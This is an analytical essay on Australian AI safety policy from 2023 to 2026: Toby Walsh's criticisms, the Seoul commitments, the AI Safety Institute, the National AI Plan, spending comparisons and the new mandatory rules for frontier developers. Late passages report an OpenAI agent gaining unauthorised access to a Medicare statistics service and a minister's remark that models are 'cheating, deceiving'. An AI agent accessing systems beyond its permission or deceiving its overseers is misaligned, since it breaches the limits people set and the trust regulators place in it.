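His spending figures are too vague to check precisely, because he named no countries or period and didn't say whether he was counting private money. Population explains part of the gap, since the US has about thirteen times as many people as Australia. If Australia was spending A$50 million, an American programme of the same size per head would cost about A$650 million. That is still well short of billions, so Walsh was probably right that Australia was spending less, though not necessarily about how much less.

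When Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said that "we need to act now" so that safety would not be "a bolt-on feature down the track", according to the Australian government. In 2024, under Husic, the government partly answered the complaint about inaction by proposing *mandatory guardrails*, binding rules for high-risk AI. The countries at Bletchley had agreed to develop national policies of this kind. But Husic lost his post in May 2025, and the government dropped the guardrails later that year.

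### What Australia promised at Seoul

In March 2025 a group of Australian AI experts accused their government of failing to keep its word. Their press release, republished by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), said that participants at Seoul had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes" and that only Australia had yet to establish one. Two weeks later, *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), in The Strategist, called Australia the only signatory "yet to meet its commitments".

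The Seoul Declaration does mention creating institutes, but the experts left out that the leaders only supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to do so. The annex contains no firmer promise. The ministers who met the next day did not commit to founding institutes either, but planned to share testing methods through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions".

The government kept its promise to join the international network of institutes. Australia had no institute of its own, but by the time of the Paris summit it was one of the network's ten founding members, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), at the University of Technology Sydney, also described the 2024 commitment as a promise to join the network.

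The claim that Australia was alone needs a qualification too. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Declaration, but neither is on the department's list of network members. The EU is listed, so the critics presumably counted its AI Office as covering both countries.

The critics' best evidence comes from the government. When Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, announced an institute on 25 November 2025, he agreed with his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, that Australia had committed to it in Seoul, according to the transcript Ayres published, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*. Australian officials may have promised more during the talks than the leaders put in writing, or the ministers may only have been claiming credit. Australia didn't breach the written text, but by the ministers' account it took eighteen months to act on its commitment.

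Another sentence from Seoul is more relevant to Walsh's complaints about regulation. In the text published by the Australian government, the ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries. This wording is also loose, and a government could answer that its existing laws are such a framework. But Australia proposed new rules and then withdrew them, which is harder to reconcile with the ministers' statement than the lack of an institute.

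### The AI Safety Institute

Walsh reacted to the announcement with one word, "Bravo!" Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported it and noted that he had previously said Australia "desperately" needed an institute. Other researchers were pleased but had conditions. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland wanted a leader focused on frontier AI, with credibility in Silicon Valley. His colleague Alexander Saeri said the institute would need enough money for the computing power to probe frontier systems. Alex Hawke, the opposition's spokesman on industry, said the announcement didn't make up for "Labor's dithering".

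The institute is part of the industry department. Ayres and Charlton write in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that its job is to evaluate new AI capabilities, advise where laws need updating and help make sure AI companies comply with the law. David Tuffley of Griffith University welcomed the institute but could see no clear regulatory powers, or consequences for companies that behave badly.

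Ayres expected the institute to be running early in 2026. That March it was still recruiting staff, according to *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026), whose full title describes the plan as not "much more than a single dot point". By July, Charlton was calling the institute "a national testing capability" and warning that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) described Charlton's speech as the most detailed public account yet of the institute's work, but argued for more ambition.

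According to its page on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources website, the institute works with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding. Such agreements are usually not binding, so its access to new models probably depends on the companies' goodwill, much as the Bletchley testing plan did. Australia has also worked with other countries on several tests of how AI works in different languages and whether AI agents might leak data, commit fraud or pose cyber threats. Some of these tests may predate the institute, since Australia joined the network first.

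The institute's announced budget was A$30 million. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argued for up to A$100 million every year, more than three times the announced budget, and called that sum a "rounding error" in a federal budget of A$735 billion.

### The National AI Plan and existing law

Walsh's enthusiasm lasted about a week, until the government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan focused on economic opportunities and relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails. Walsh told Scimex that it "says all the right things but lacks ambition and commitment". He asked why the government had backtracked on rules that Husic had vocally supported, and why Australia didn't need new AI regulation if Europe did. He said that governments don't let the drug industry regulate itself, and that technology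 companies affect people's health just as much.

The government had a reasonable case. Charlton had argued a week earlier that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that any rules made then would "unquestionably be out of date" within six to twelve months. An institute could keep learning and advise regulators as new risks appeared. He and Ayres also said Australia already had "strong, adaptive laws" on consumer rights, online safety and fair competition.

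Several experts in the same collection as Walsh supported this approach. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia thought AI was almost impossible to define precisely enough for a court without including ordinary software. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at Walsh's own university, liked the idea of auditing existing law and then filling the gaps. Emmanuelle Walkowiak, an economist at RMIT University, wanted firms to be free to experiment before anyone fully understood how AI would change work.

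Charlton's point about speed is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against general duties, because a requirement to report serious incidents still applies after a company releases a new model. Chahl's problem with definitions is also much smaller if a law applies only to the few companies that build frontier AI.

Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney supported the government's approach of amending existing laws but saw "very little political appetite" for doing it. This mattered because relying on existing law is a sound policy only if the government fixes the gaps it finds. The Treasury had consulted in 2024 on competition rules that might limit the power of AI providers, he said, and hadn't even published the submissions. His objection was close to Walsh's complaint of two years before.

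Walsh made his case for new laws at the National Press Club in February 2026. According to Information Age, he said AI was bringing "fresh harms" that needed fresh laws, and pointed out that Australia had been forced to pass new laws against distributing deepfake nudes. This example supports the government's approach nearly as much as it supports his argument, because lawmakers found a gap and passed a law to fill it, as that approach intends.

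Walsh's argument about timing was better. He argued that Australia had restricted children's use of social media only after it had harmed many of them, and he feared the same delay with AI. He still considered the age limit a success, and he told his audience that regulating AI "would be a real vote winner", UNSW reported.

### How much Australia spends

Walsh also compared the National AI Plan with UK announcements. He said public and private investors had promised A$48 billion for British AI in the previous month alone, while the Australian plan included "just $30 million" for the safety institute.

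These two figures aren't directly comparable, because one includes private investment across a whole industry and the other is the public budget of a single institute. The UK also has about two and a half times Australia's population, so A$48 billion there is equivalent per person to about A$19 billion in Australia. Australia was also attracting private money. Tuffley complained that the plan celebrated billions from Microsoft and Amazon without addressing how much control those companies would gain over the country's digital infrastructure.

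Walsh's more specific examples make a fairer comparison. He listed about A$1 billion for a British fund to invest in AI start-ups, A$250 million for AI in science and A$500 million for computing power for universities and start-ups. If all of this was public money, it comes to A$1.75 billion, or about A$700 million for a country of Australia's size. The A$30 million is less than a twentieth of that. The true gap was smaller because the Australian plan also included other spending, such as a funding round for research partnerships between universities and industry.

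His case on computing power was strong, though. Sue Keay, director of UNSW's AI Institute, pointed out that the government was only starting to "assess the landscape" of what was available, while other countries had been building since at least 2018. The Australian Academy of Science, which welcomed the plan more warmly, also found no concrete action on computing beyond data centres.

There is reason for some caution, because university researchers like Walsh would be among the first to benefit from more public money for research and computing. That gives him a stake, though it doesn't make him wrong. He was also comparing promises rather than actual spending. The British promises were at most a month old, and in 2023 he had complained that Australian governments announce investments and never spend the money.

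Walsh was still calling for more money in 2026, when Michael West Media's *Warning of ‘supercharged harm’ from unregulated AI* (2026) reported that he wanted Australia to urgently raise its spending on AI and on research and development. He wanted the country to have its own computing power, data and experts. The government's view was similar. The day before Walsh's address, Charlton had told a conference of economists that Australia couldn't "lease someone else's brainpower" and had to build its own.

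### From private advice to public criticism

Walsh is a former member of the Temporary AI Expert Group, a panel of 12 that advised the government, according to the biography that Medianet (2026) distributed with his Press Club speech. He said in the speech that the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, including his view that Australia needed dedicated AI legislation.

The government had planned to replace the group with a permanent advisory board. According to Information Age, it spent A$188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, then quietly scrapped the board in August 2025. Walsh asked why ministers wouldn't want independent advice that was free and private. He promised that he and his colleagues would keep advising, but in public, which he expected the government to find "much more uncomfortable than I will".

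The institute doesn't fully replace such a board. Its staff can test models, which a part-time panel could not, but they work for a department whose minister also has to promote the AI industry. Outside experts would have had less to lose by telling the minister he was wrong.

Walsh's public advice also annoyed parliament in October 2026. That June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before parliament's joint committee on AI on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he was contrite and said the company had taken measures to prevent a repeat. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not attend. The next day Walsh wrote in The Guardian that it was "disappointing that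 the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon.

Two weeks later Walsh appeared before the committee. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, reports that the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh hadn't sent the committee those tough questions in advance. Duniam had a point, since hard questions are more useful before a hearing than after it. But members of a committee that questions one of the world's largest AI companies should be able to come up with their own, or ask Walsh for some.

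### The return of mandatory rules

Less than a year after publishing the plan, the government changed course. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia and a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that the regulator would be able to penalise companies. It is unclear whether the AI Safety Institute can do so.

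Developers of frontier AI would have to assess risks, strengthen their cybersecurity, report incidents to the government, let outsiders evaluate their models and keep publishing their safety frameworks. Much of this resembles what companies promised voluntarily at Seoul, but breaches would carry penalties. Marles had called for more accountability at Bletchley, three years before his government proposed these requirements.

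It is hard to credit the summits with the change, however. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the plan as a response to the Medicare incident. The plan is also narrower than the guardrails that the government dropped in 2025, which would have covered high-risk AI in general. The new duties apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models, so a business that used an older model to screen job applicants would probably not be affected.

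The duties are not yet law. The government has set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).
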